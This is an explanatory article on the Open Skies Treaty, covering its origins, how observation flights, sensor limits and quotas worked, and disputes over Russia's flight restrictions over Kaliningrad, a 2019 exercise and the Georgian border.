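# The collapse of the Open Skies Treaty and the dispute over unequal intelligence gains

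## Why did rival states agree to be photographed from the air?

The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory, photograph it with agreed cameras, and share the pictures. Twenty-five states signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, a few months after the Soviet Union broke up. It entered into force on 1 January 2002 and grew to 34 members, whose territory stretched from Vancouver to Vladivostok. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. American officials complained that Russia restricted some flights and used the pictures to choose targets. Russian officials complained that the United States would still get the pictures from its allies after leaving. People had suspected that one side gained more than the other long before either country left.

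A confidence-building measure reduces the fear of attack by making military activity more visible, without limiting weapons. Advance notice of a large exercise, for example, doesn't stop tanks from moving but tells neighbours why they are. Verification means checking whether a state keeps to an agreement, as when inspectors count the tanks at a base against a treaty limit. National technical means are a state's own methods of observing others without their consent, chiefly reconnaissance satellites. For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had a near monopoly on these. An aerial photograph adds less for a government that already has one from orbit, so the same flight could be much more useful to Budapest than to Washington.

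### Eisenhower's offer and the Soviet refusal

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet leadership that the two superpowers exchange military blueprints and accept unlimited aerial reconnaissance of each other's territory, according to the scholarly article *Open Skies: The 1955 Proposal and its Current Revival*. The stated aim was to prevent a surprise attack. Eisenhower also presented the flights as a first step towards disarmament, because if each side could see what the other had, the two might later agree on limits and be able to check them. No such limits existed in 1955. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004), in *Open Skies*, a history that former Hungarian negotiators helped to write, note that the two governments had not even tried to negotiate arms control since 1946.

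Both sides would get the same thing on paper, but the Americans stood to learn far more because the Soviet Union was a closed society and the United States was not. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, a briefing for members of Congress, adds that before satellites, overflight was the only way to get the intelligence Washington needed about forces inside the Soviet Union. Dunay and colleagues cite a harsher reading by the arms control scholar Allan Krass, that by 1955 the United States had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces and lacked only accurate target data, which the flights would have supplied. They doubt that any American politician planned such a strike, but a Soviet general could hardly have been as confident of that.

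The Soviet leadership replied that the flights would legalize espionage. That August, Premier Nikolai Bulganin also told the Supreme Soviet that both countries were large enough to hide whatever they liked, and that the plan covered only their home territory, not their forces in other states. The second objection had some force, because the United States was building a network of bases abroad. In October the Americans offered to extend the inspections to overseas bases, but the Soviets still refused. This fits the explanation in *Peter Jones's "Open Skies"* (Jones, 2014), a summary of a book-length history of the talks, that the refusal came largely from fear that the flights would expose Soviet weakness.

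Dunay and colleagues cite the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who thought Eisenhower was genuinely worried about surprise attack but also saw the proposal as part of a campaign to discredit Soviet peace overtures. Eisenhower also had another option, since he had approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that would photograph the Soviet Union with or without permission. The offer worked very well as publicity. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) recounts that it brought Eisenhower some of the best approval ratings of his presidency. It also let American diplomats contrast their openness with Soviet secrecy.

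Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in 1960, which hardened Moscow against agreed aerial inspection, and satellites soon took over much of the work that such flights might have done. Negotiators returned to aerial inspection in the mid-1980s, at a conference in Stockholm on rules for military exercises. Soviet delegates objected that a foreign aircraft could carry hidden intelligence equipment and survey sites unrelated to the exercise. Twenty days before the conference closed, the chief of the Soviet General Staff arrived and accepted inspection from the air and on the ground. The delegates left the two states involved to agree on which aircraft to use, so the dispute remained unresolved and resumed in 1990.

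### Bush's revival of the idea in 1989

On 12 May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in a speech at Texas A&M University. Eisenhower had proposed the plan for two countries, but Bush extended it to all members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, as the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, had urged. Both superpowers had good satellites by then, and Bush described the flights as a complement to them, as the Los Angeles Times reported that day in *Bush Revives Ike's 'Open Skies' Proposal*. Much of the purpose was political. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had promised *glasnost*, or openness, and inviting him to open Soviet airspace would test how far that promise went. Spitzer (2019), in *Cooperative transparency*, adds that Bush wanted to regain the initiative in arms control.

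Bush also favored the overflights because he expected the United States to learn more from them than the Soviets would, so an unequal gain was part of the American case from the start. *Open Skies*, Masters's explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Bush's later recollection that the United States was already so open that he expected the Soviets to learn little. "We had much to learn about the Soviet Union," Bush wrote.

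A recollection written years afterwards deserves some caution, but the preparations in Washington are consistent with it. The flights would expose the American homeland to extensive aerial monitoring for the first time, so officials assessed how much the country could accept. According to Dunay and colleagues, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies concluded that one Warsaw Pact flight a week, with enough notice, would pose no unacceptable risk to sensitive programmes. Meanwhile, according to Jones, the intelligence agencies tried to secure rules that would let the United States use far more sophisticated sensors than anyone else.

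### From Ottawa to Helsinki

Delegations from 23 states met in Ottawa in February 1990 and again in Budapest that April and May. They had reserved dates in May for a signing ceremony, but neither round produced a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had both started with the idea of a deal between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, while the Warsaw Pact was breaking up during the talks. The East European delegations no longer wanted Moscow to speak for them, and they wanted to photograph the Soviet Union above all.

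The main source for NATO's reasoning is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993), which draws on testimony from the chief American negotiator, John Hawes. The account below of what each side wanted and got also draws on Dunay and colleagues and the Congressional Research Service.

| Issue | NATO's position | Soviet position | Treaty of 1992 |
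|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | All of it open, subject to flight safety | Large areas closed for national security | All of it open, subject to flight safety |
| Aircraft | Normally the observing party's (the state that conducts the flight) | The observed party's (the state below) | The observing party's, unless the observed party insists on its own |
| Sensors | At first, any imaging sensor | Cameras, and later a coarse radar | Four agreed types with capped sharpness, on sale to every member |
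| Pictures | At first, sharing only within each alliance | Equal access for all | A copy for the observed party, and for any other member that pays |
| Bases in non-member states | Outside the regime | Open to flights | Outside the regime |

The Soviet Union argued for equality in sensors and pictures, which NATO initially opposed. Hawes explained to the committee that if Warsaw Pact governments saw the Western pictures, they would learn how visible their own forces were and get better at hiding them.

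NATO gave up its position in stages. The East European governments could no longer rely on Soviet sensors and did not want to, and early in the talks they won a promise that every participant would have access to equally capable equipment. Because Western governments still restricted exports of their best sensors, the shared standard had to be lower, and the negotiators settled on cameras good enough to tell a tank from a truck. Once the sensors had fixed limits, any state could calculate what a foreign aircraft would see, so withholding the pictures protected little. The East Europeans also wanted as many pictures of Russia as possible, including those from other countries' flights.

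Jones gives more of the credit to Bush and Gorbachev. In this account, the military and intelligence bureaucracies on both sides distrusted the project, and the two presidents had to insist on a genuine and equal regime; Bush personally forced his intelligence agencies to give up their bid for an advantage. The two accounts are compatible, because Jones also credits the smaller states without satellites, and a president's order to accept equality would not by itself have settled how sharp the cameras should be.

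Soviet negotiators knew that American satellites already captured more detail than the proposed cameras would, but they did not want every member to have images as good as those cameras would produce. They also opposed sharp infrared imagery, which records heat, arguing that it would help an attacker plan a strike and so went beyond building confidence. American officials made a similar complaint about Russian flights a quarter of a century later. The Soviet side secured a coarser resolution limit for infrared and a three-year delay before anyone could use it without the observed party's consent.

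The questions of territory and aircraft took longest to settle, and events outside the talks largely settled them. In November 1990 the members of the two alliances, 22 states after German reunification, signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. Before the signing, the Soviet Union had moved about 57,300 of these weapons east of the Urals, where inspectors could not go. Most of the other signatories had no satellites to track them. The treaty also lacked the aerial inspection system NATO had proposed. An Open Skies agreement covering Siberia would help with both problems, and *An Open Question* (2020), an analysis by the nuclear-risk research group Open Nuclear Network, traces the early emphasis on verification to this episode. The Soviet Union also stood to gain from the wider area,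 because its strategists highly valued flights over the United States, which no other agreement on offer would have allowed.

The Soviet military held out against Open Skies until August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. Opponents of Open Skies then lost their posts. When full talks resumed in Vienna that November, the Soviet delegation agreed to open the entire country, provided that flights over it used Soviet aircraft and sensors, which would rule out hidden equipment. The other delegations preferred to bring their own aircraft, but they accepted the condition, which became known as the "taxi option".

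The sources disagree about when this trade took place. Dunay and colleagues credit the foreign ministers James Baker and Eduard Shevardnadze with a compromise at Irkutsk in October 1990. In his letter submitting the treaty to Bush, however, Baker dates the Soviet change on territory to after the coup (State Department, 1992), and the Congressional Research Service dates it to November 1991. The later date is more plausible, since Dunay and colleagues themselves describe a deadlock that lasted through the summer of 1991. Perhaps the ministers outlined a bargain that the Soviet military would not yet honour.

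### Ratification, and what each side now expected

The treaty could not take effect until Russia, Belarus and Ukraine ratified it, and all three were slow to do so. Ukraine's parliament approved it in March 2000, after two failed votes. Russia's armed forces still feared espionage, and a standoff between President Boris Yeltsin and the Duma, the lower house of parliament, delayed ratification for years. Russia ratified in 2001, after Yeltsin had resigned. While the treaty was pending, the signatories flew about 400 trial missions by mutual agreement. Twenty-six states belonged when it entered into force on 1 January 2002, including the two formed when Czechoslovakia split. Eight more joined later: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden.

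By then the expected gains looked different from those of 1989, when Bush promoted Open Skies in the belief that the United States would learn more. The Senate committee concluded in 1993 that the flights would, at least initially, offer the United States little information of value. American satellites already covered Russia, and the camera limits kept the aircraft from adding much. Hawes expected the many members without their own satellites to gain the most. Russian officials also expected their country to benefit. Dunay and colleagues quote an analytical note prepared for the Duma in February 2001, before it ratified the treaty, which estimated that the treaty would supply 6–7% of Russia's total volume of information and would partly make up for Western superiority in gathering it. The note may overstate the benefits because it was written for a ratification debate, and a share of volume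 is a poor measure of usefulness.

Neither calculation involved reducing arsenals. As the Senate committee pointed out, the treaty does not require any member to destroy weapons or limit what they can do. Under a treaty that caps tanks, pictures help inspectors check what they find against the limit, whereas under Open Skies the pictures themselves are what members exchange. The negotiators could equalize the right to fly, the quality of the cameras and access to the film, but not what each government already knew or how it would use the pictures. The committee expected few disputes over compliance because the treaty contained so few specific prohibitions.

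## How did an observation flight work, and how did the rules try to keep it equal?

An American crew had to finish their observation flight over Russia within 96 hours of their scheduled arrival there. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) contains the main articles, including their deadlines. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, a copy from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, contains the annexes on inspection and testing.

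### From notice to take-off

The United States had to give Russia at least 72 hours' notice of the crew's arrival and tell every other member at the same time. The notice listed the aircraft, the landing place, everyone on board and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia had a day to acknowledge the notice.

Three days' notice gives a host time to suspend sensitive exercises, as the Congressional Research Service points out. But during those days Russian commanders knew only that a flight was coming, where it would start and roughly how far it would go. The crew handed over the mission plan, with the route and altitudes, after reaching the airfield, and could take off 24 hours later. A flight from Kubinka, near Moscow, could cover 5,000 kilometres, and one from Magadan in the far east 6,500, so many bases might lie on the route. Once the Russians had the plan, a day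 was enough to move a new aircraft into a hangar, but hardly enough to hide a division massing at a border.

When the aircraft landed, both sides checked the covers over its sensor openings. The covers could be removed only from the outside, so the crew could not have taken pictures on the way in. Up to ten Russian inspectors then had eight hours to search the aircraft, and they could bring X-ray machines, ultrasonic scanners and a video probe for looking into closed spaces. The treaty bans almost all other recording equipment from the aircraft. According to American officials' article-by-article analysis, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the ban's main aim was to prevent signals intelligence, the interception of radio and other electronic signals. If the inspectors still doubted the cameras, Russia could demand a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a test target,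 and the crew could then add up to a day to the 96 hours.

Russia had four hours to accept the mission plan or propose changes. If the two sides still disagreed eight hours after the crew submitted the plan, the Americans could refuse to fly, and the flight would not count against either country's quota.

### The flight and the film

Two Russian monitors and an interpreter flew with the Americans, along with one more monitor for each station where the crew controlled a sensor. The American aircraft, the OC-135B, had room for them, with 35 seats according to the camera maker Teledyne Imaging. The monitors could walk around the aircraft, enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and write down when each sensor was running. Air traffic controllers had to give the flight priority over ordinary traffic.

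The aircraft had to fly straight between the points on its flight plan and could not circle, so the crew could photograph a base in passing but could not stay overhead to watch what people there were doing. They also could not send pictures to the ground during the flight. Afterward, the two sides sealed the film in containers together.

After an American flight over Russia, a laboratory in Russia had three days to develop the film from the time the aircraft reached its exit airfield. If the Americans took the film home, they had ten days. Either way, two officials from the other country could watch every step and bring thermometers and chemical tests, because bad processing can ruin a good photograph. The Americans kept the original negative, and Russia received a copy made directly from it. Some aircraft carried duplicate cameras and produced two originals. The country that had not supplied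 the aircraft chose which original to take, so the supplier gained nothing by putting better film in one camera.

Within seven days of leaving, the Americans sent all members a report of where and when each sensor had run. Any member could use the report to order copies of the pictures from all or part of the flight, at its own expense. A large country therefore could not keep the pictures from its many flights to itself.

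Members may use the photographs only for the treaty's purposes, which are broad and include openness, monitoring arms control agreements and managing crises. The treaty provides for inspections of aircraft and film laboratories, but not of how intelligence agencies later use the photographs. Russia also could not easily check whether a member had passed its copies to a non-member, which became its main worry after the United States left.

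### Who could fly over whom

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may conduct. A country's active quota cannot exceed its passive quota. Any two members also have equal rights to fly over each other, so if Germany may fly over Russia three times, Russia may fly over Germany three times. Larger countries generally have larger passive quotas. The United States had 42, and Russia and Belarus, which joined as a single party, shared 42. Germany, France, Britain and several others had 12 each, and Portugal had two.

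The treaty sets shorter maximum flight distances for small countries than for large ones, from 250 kilometres for the Faroe Islands, which belong to Denmark, to 6,500 kilometres from two airfields in Russia. No point on a country's mainland may be farther from the nearest airfield used for these flights than 35% of the maximum distance from that airfield, so a crew can reach any point there and return with at least 30% of the distance to spare.

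The two sides had equal rights to fly but did not use them equally. In the first distribution of flights, the United States claimed eight over Russia and Belarus. Russia and Belarus could have claimed eight over the United States, but they asked for only four and used the rest of their quota mostly over Europe. The United States could therefore expect four flights, although it had agreed to accept 42 a year.

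Flight rights were fairly balanced between Russia and the West as a whole, but much less so between Russia and the United States. In that first distribution, other members had the right to 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, while Russia and Belarus had the right to 26 over other members. No NATO country claimed a flight over another NATO country. The Russian Foreign Ministry later argued that Russia carried the heaviest burden because it had hosted more than 500 missions, the most of any member. That is a fair measure of how often foreigners photographed Russia, but Russia had also won the right to conduct a similar number of flights.

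The treaty limits how much more lopsided NATO's members could have made this by transferring their flights to the country with the best analysts. Transfers require the host's agreement, and no member may conduct more than half of the flights that another must accept, or use more than half of its own active quota on one country. The United States could therefore never have flown more than 21 of the 42 missions over Russia and Belarus in a year. American officials gave the example of Germany, which could conduct no more than six flights over Russia, however many its allies transferred to it. They said the limits were meant to ensure wide participation and keep a few states from monopolizing the regime.

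The cap applies to flights and does not stop countries from working together. The United States often shared missions with European allies on American aircraft (Graef, 2020, *Saving the Open Skies Treaty*). This gave the allies seats on an expensive aircraft and the United States partners on flights it might otherwise have made alone.

### The host's own aircraft

Russia could also refuse the American aircraft and supply one of its own. This "taxi option" was the Soviet safeguard against hidden equipment. Russia had to announce its choice soon after members scheduled the coming quarter's flights, and could not change it later.

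Under the taxi option, the visitor has the opposite worry, that the host might offer a slow aircraft with poor cameras. To prevent this, the treaty requires a host that insists on its own aircraft to provide all four kinds of sensor. The cameras and infrared scanner must perform at the limit, and the radar close to it, whereas a visitor may bring cameras that fall short of the limit. The host's aircraft must also be able to cover at least half the planned distance without refuelling. The visitors direct the sensors during the flight and may operate them themselves. At first, until the end of 2005, a host needed to provide only one panoramic camera, which sweeps from side to side, or a pair of ordinary ones.

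### Sensor limits and the minimum height

| Sensor | Finest ground resolution allowed | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 cm | At most four cameras, covering up to 50 km on each side of the route |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | None on the width of ground covered |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | One device; until the end of 2005, only with the host's consent |
| Radar, which works through cloud and at night | 3 m | A strip up to 25 km wide, on one side of the aircraft at a time |

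Ground resolution is the smallest distance between two objects at which a sensor still shows them as separate, so a smaller number means a sharper picture. American and Russian engineers measured radar resolution differently, and three metres by the American method was five metres by the Russian one. As a compromise, the treaty gives both figures.

Every sensor must also be on sale to all members, so a country cannot use a secret, superior camera, and a host can buy the same model its visitor uses to find out what it shows.

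The treaty could have listed approved cameras and stopped there, but the same camera takes sharper pictures from lower down. Each camera therefore needs a minimum height. For a digital camera the calculation is short:

ground covered by one pixel = height × pixel size ÷ focal length

The focal length is the distance behind the lens at which a faraway scene comes into focus. For example, if a camera with pixels 5 micrometres wide and a 100 mm focal length flies at 3,000 metres, each pixel covers 3,000 × 0.000005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.15 metres, or 15 centimetres, of ground. As a rule of thumb, a camera needs about two pixels to show a gap, so its ground resolution is roughly 30 centimetres, which is the treaty's limit. This camera's minimum height is therefore 3,000 metres. At 1,500 metres it would resolve about 15 centimetres and break the treaty.

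With a 200 mm lens, the minimum altitude would rise to 6,000 metres, so a government that buys a longer lens has to fly higher and gets no more detail. More pixels do let each picture cover a wider strip of ground at the same sharpness. According to Teledyne Imaging, the OC-135B's crew used three film cameras at about 900 metres and the panoramic one at about 11,000.

Before a type of aircraft could fly missions, the member state that owned it had to present it to the other members for a week of tests, with up to 40 foreign specialists present. The aircraft flew over a target of black and white bars of different widths. The narrowest bar that the specialists could still see as separate gave the ground resolution, from which they calculated the minimum height. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Decision Number Thirteen to the Treaty on Open Skies* (1994) set out how to calculate that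 height for film and video cameras. If the specialists could not agree on the test report, the aircraft could not fly missions.

*When better resolution is not good* (1996), a US Air Force paper, describes how engineers tried to achieve exactly the permitted resolution in changing weather and flight conditions, when they would normally try to make a camera as sharp as possible. During the mission, the crew had to record their height with the pictures, and if a detour took the aircraft below a sensor's minimum height, the host could order that sensor turned off.

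At a resolution of 30 centimetres, a tank 3.5 metres wide is about twelve times as wide as the smallest visible gap. An analyst can tell it from a truck, count the vehicles in a depot, and see whether a railway line or runway is new. The Congressional Research Service says the flights provide basic information on forces and infrastructure, but not the detail needed to study things such as electronic equipment. On the radar, which is limited to a resolution of three metres, the same tank would be little more than a spot.

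Bell and Wier point out that anyone could buy satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimetres, sharper than the treaty allowed. The comparison slightly favours the satellites, because satellite companies usually quote the ground covered by one pixel, whereas the treaty counts the smallest gap a person can see, which normally takes more than one pixel.

### When could a host restrict a flight?

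A host cannot close an area for reasons of national security. The American analysis is explicit about this, even for areas that a government has marked as prohibited to ordinary aircraft. The host may propose changes to a mission plan on three grounds:

- The weather makes the flight unsafe.
- An airfield that the crew need is out of use.
- The plan breaks the treaty's own rules, for example on distance or height.

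Some routes cross airspace that is dangerous for a legitimate reason, such as a firing range. The host must say what the danger is, and either work around the activity or offer another altitude, route or time. Any alternative must still let the crew observe every point in the country.

The weak spot is the word "observe", because an aircraft can photograph a base without flying over it. Its cameras may cover ground up to 50 kilometres away on either side, so a host can move the route to one side and maintain that the base is still in view. The host can also ask the crew to fly higher. By the formula above, doubling the height doubles the smallest gap that a camera can show, and the rules on changing a mission plan set no limit on how much detail a visitor may lose this way.

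The one fixed exclusion is that the aircraft must stay at least ten kilometres from the border with any country outside the treaty. According to the American analysis hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, this rule reduces accidental photography of the neighbouring country and spares the host country complaints from that neighbour. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, two of the main disputes later were Russia's refusal to allow flights within ten kilometres of its border with Georgia, which was a treaty member, and its limit on flight distances over Kaliningrad.

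During the flight, the crew may leave the planned route because of bad weather, a technical fault or a medical emergency. They may also leave it if air traffic controllers redirect them, but only if the controllers are responding to events beyond the host's control. The negotiators added this condition so that a host could not use its controllers to steer an aircraft away from something embarrassing.

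A host may ban a flight that breaks the treaty or whose crew arrive more than 24 hours late. It must then give all members a written explanation within seven days. This could embarrass a government with a poor excuse, but the crew still went without their pictures. In any such argument, the crew were in a weaker position than the host because they had come a long way, the 96 hours were running, and they had to choose between a worse route and no flight.

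### The commission in Vienna

A government with a complaint could take it to the Open Skies Consultative Commission (OSCC), in which every member has a seat. The commission considers questions of compliance, settles differences over what the treaty means, admits new members and reviews the quotas each year. It had to meet at least four times a year and now holds monthly plenary meetings, according to *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, a page of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which hosts the commission.

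The commission decides by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no member objects. A member accused of a violation can therefore block a ruling against it, and the treaty provides no court or arbitrator to settle the dispute instead. The proceedings are confidential unless the members decide otherwise, which makes it harder to shame a member publicly. A dissatisfied government can keep arguing or leave on six months' notice. If it leaves, the remaining members must hold a conference about the consequences.

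Governments had understandable reasons to accept such a weak arrangement. Sixteen of the 25 original signatories belonged to NATO, and if the commission had decided by majority vote, they could have given themselves sharper cameras over Russian objections. Russia's veto prevented that, and the American veto protected the United States from changes that Russia might have wanted.

The veto mattered because the commission has power over technical questions. It can redistribute flights, approve new kinds of sensor and revise how costs are shared without sending anything to national parliaments. Every member must approve a formal amendment and then ratify it at home.

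Even technical decisions could be slow. The treaty specifies black-and-white film for still cameras, and by the 2000s film was disappearing. *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023) recounts that a working group took up digital cameras in 2006 and needed four years of talks and tests to overcome reservations, mainly from Russia. In 2010 the commission allowed digital cameras by classing them as video cameras, which avoided an amendment. Russia was the first to order them, and its new cameras later alarmed American officials.

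The need for consensus could also stop flights. In 2018 Georgia refused to support any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over its territory, and missions stalled, according to BITS (2018), a research centre in Berlin. Members did not agree on a slightly different distribution, for flights in 2019, until 22 October. Under the treaty, if members cannot agree within three weeks on the flights over a particular country, the previous year's distribution for that country stands, but this rule did not keep the aircraft flying in 2018.

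## Did Russia's flight restrictions break the treaty?

The commission in Vienna could not rule against Russia without Russia's consent, so governments had to judge the Russian restrictions for themselves. The treaty's text is fairly clear on most of them. Russia had no right to limit how far a crew could fly over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and it had a weak excuse for calling off part of an agreed flight over a military exercise in 2019. Its closure of a strip along the Georgian border was legal only if two breakaway regions of Georgia were independent states, which no other member believed. Russia had dropped several lesser restrictions by 2017.

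Graef (2020), in *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance*, sorts the disputes into three groups: flight safety, the status of disputed territory, and national security. The third group includes the American allegation that Russia used Open Skies pictures to choose targets. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, conceded in May 2020 that this was "not a violation per se" (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*). The legal case against Russia therefore rests on the disputes over flight safety and territory.

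### Height limits and travelling officials

Members often argued about flight safety, sometimes over matters as small as whether a crew could fly on a public holiday. Many governments wanted more discretion than the treaty gave them to change a flight's route or altitude.

Russia set a minimum altitude for observation flights over Chechnya, the republic in the Caucasus where it had fought two wars against separatists. The United States objected for years, and Russia lifted the limit in April 2016. Four Democratic senators later cited the change as evidence that diplomacy could settle the remaining disputes.

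Russia also set height limits over the centre of Moscow. Graef found that many members do the same over their capitals, and the commission took up the question as part of a wider discussion of air traffic control. It is hard to single out Russia for such a common practice, even if it violates the treaty's text.

Another dispute concerned travelling officials. In 2014 Russia made an American crew leave their agreed route because an important person was travelling, and a British crew had a similar experience in June 2015, according to what appears to be a State Department text on the blog Vessel of Interest (2016). Russia called the trips *force majeure*, meaning events beyond its control, although a government plans its own officials' travel. In June 2017 it promised to stop.

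Crews also could not fly near the border between Russia and Ukraine, on either side, after a civilian airliner was shot down there in 2014 and the danger to aircraft was plainly real. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties, Closing Skies* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, raised this in a speech in June 2015.

### The 500-kilometre limit over Kaliningrad

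Kaliningrad is a small, heavily militarized region on the Baltic Sea, cut off from the rest of Russia. In April 2014, a month after Russia annexed Crimea, a Polish crew flew an unusually long route over it. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained that the aircraft had flown back and forth, disrupted the region's only international airport and led to serious costs. That June Russia announced that crews could fly no more than 500 kilometres over Kaliningrad on a single mission. The Heritage Foundation (2020), a conservative American think tank, acknowledges that the limit did not put any particular place out of bounds. A crew could still photograph any base it chose, but perhaps not every base on one flight.

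The Polish flight is a poor justification for Russia's restrictions. Observation flights take priority over ordinary air traffic, so members accepted some disruption to airlines when they signed. The treaty forbids a crew from crossing the same point twice without the host's agreement, but if the Polish flight plan broke that rule, Russian officials could have objected before the flight.

Russia also maintained that the treaty allowed the limit. Annex E, in NTI's copy of the treaty, gives a government three ways to provide for territory that is separate from its mainland:

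- It can apply the mainland's 35% rule, which limits how far any point may be from an airfield.
- If the territory is more than 600 kilometres from the mainland, it must arrange special procedures, which may include refuelling stops.
- If the territory is less than 600 kilometres from the mainland, and the 35% rule does not cover it, the government may set a separate maximum flight distance.

Only the last of these permits a separate limit, and it has two conditions. Kaliningrad meets the condition on distance from the mainland, since it is less than 400 kilometres away. It fails the other because the whole region lies within 35% of the maximum flight distance from Kubinka, near Moscow. By 2014 that maximum was 5,500 kilometres, up from 5,000 in the original treaty, and 35% of it is 1,925 kilometres. The far side of Kaliningrad is only about 1,100 kilometres from Kubinka.

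Graef describes the conditions a little differently, saying that either a gap of more than 600 kilometres or a lack of coverage under the 35% rule is grounds for a separate limit. Kaliningrad meets neither condition, so Russia's argument fails on this reading too.

Russia had the right to set a maximum flight distance for a new airfield. In 2014 it opened Khrabrovo, inside Kaliningrad, to observation flights, and missions starting there could have had their own limit. But the dispute was about missions from Kubinka, an existing airfield. The State Department argued, in the text on Vessel of Interest, that no provision lets a host set a smaller limit within the maximum distance for an existing airfield.

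A March 2004 decision by the commission makes Russia's position even harder to defend. According to Graef, it forbids members to reduce the maximum distance of flights from an existing airfield, or to increase the number of flights others need to be able to observe the entire territory. Russia replied that it had done neither. It argued that crews from Kubinka could still fly 5,500 kilometres, with no more than 500 of them over Kaliningrad, and that a single flight could still cover 77 to 98% of the region.

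American officials countered that 500 kilometres was about half the distance needed for full coverage, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*. Both estimates could be right, depending on the width of the strip photographed. Kaliningrad covers roughly 15,000 square kilometres, so photographing 77 to 98% of it in 500 kilometres would require a strip 23 to 30 kilometres wide, with no overlap. A panoramic camera might manage that from high altitude on a clear day. The American estimate implies a strip about 15 kilometres wide, which is closer to what a crew might get if cloud forced them to fly lower.

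Even Russia's best figure is short of 100%. Without the limit, a crew could fly from Kubinka to Kaliningrad, spend 1,000 kilometres photographing it and fly back within the 5,500 kilometres allowed. With the limit, they would need a second flight to see the rest. Even if that were one of the many flights needed anyway to photograph such a large country, as Russia could argue, its pictures would date from another week. A tank battalion that moved in the meantime might appear in both sets or in neither, which matters a great deal when counting the forces in a small region. As Graef points out, a high percentage also doesn't give Russia the right to set the limit.

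In February 2020 Russia let a joint American, Estonian and Lithuanian crew fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, the first time it had let anyone exceed its 500-kilometre limit. The extra five kilometres made almost no difference to what the crew could photograph. James Gilmore, the American ambassador to the OSCE, called the flight "very cooperative", but Ford complained that Russia treated its legal obligations more like guidelines. Russia may have allowed the flight as a sign of goodwill, or to look reasonable before an American withdrawal that its officials expected.

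### The refused flight over Tsentr

In September 2019, a joint American and Canadian crew had an agreed plan for a two-segment flight, with the second segment over Tsentr, a large exercise that the Russian armed forces hold every four years. Russia then refused the second segment, citing flight safety, and the two sides could not agree on another route. According to Davis in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia says it offered a different time and the Americans turned it down.

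A live-fire exercise is dangerous to fly over, but the host should raise hazards before the two sides agree on the mission plan. After that, air traffic controllers may redirect a crew only because of something beyond the host's control, and Russia itself had scheduled the exercise. A later flight would also have been of little use if the troops had left by then.

This was a single refusal, while the Kaliningrad limit lasted for years, but in some ways it was more serious. Neighbours worry most about large exercises because an army can use one to assemble an invasion force. By early March 2020 Russia had pledged not to refuse flights over exercises in future, according to Good Authority's *The U.S. plans to withdraw from the Open Skies treaty* (2020).

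### The Georgian border

After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognized the breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. Neither is a party to the treaty, so from 2010 Russia invoked the rule that bars observation flights within ten kilometres of a non-party's border.

If Abkhazia and South Ossetia are states, Russia correctly applied the rule limiting flights near the borders of non-members. Every other member considers them part of Georgia, which belongs to the treaty, so in their view crews may fly right up to the border. Nothing in the treaty could settle this, because the disagreement was about who owned the land.

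Crews lost few pictures, because the American panoramic camera covered a strip more than 20 kilometres wide and could photograph the closed corridor from outside, given a good height and clear weather. The Russian Foreign Ministry made the same point in its defence. Georgia cared about the principle, since a crew that kept its distance would be treating Abkhazia as a foreign country. In Crimea, it was flying that would have implied a position on sovereignty. Russia invited other members to fly there in 2014, using a local airfield for refuelling, but they stayed away because they regarded the peninsula as Ukrainian.

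Georgia and Russia kept flying over each other for a while after the war, always with Britain as a partner. In April 2012 Georgia announced that it would no longer carry out its treaty obligations towards Russia. It stopped its own flights over Russia and refused Russian flights over any of its territory. Russia called this a violation, and on the text alone it had a good case, because members must accept observation flights and the treaty has no provision for suspending that duty towards a single country. Russia's own closure applied to every member but covered only a narrow strip of its territory.

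In March 2018 Russia offered to reopen two sections of the corridor, and to keep them open if Georgia accepted Russian missions again. The two countries had not reached an agreement by the end of 2020.

### The lost season of 2018

Each autumn the members agree on the following year's flights as a single package. At the talks in October 2017, Russia requested a flight over Georgia, and Georgia responded by withholding its consent from the whole package. As a result, no member could make a regular flight in 2018.

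The dispute did the most harm to countries that had no part in it. In September 2018 Bob Corker, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that the United States could live without the data but that 32 other countries had no comparable alternative, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*. The one special flight that year took place over Ukraine on 6 December, at Ukraine's request, after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels in the Black Sea. By then the members had been able to agree on a package because Russia had left Georgia out of its requests for 2019, and regular flights resumed in the new year.

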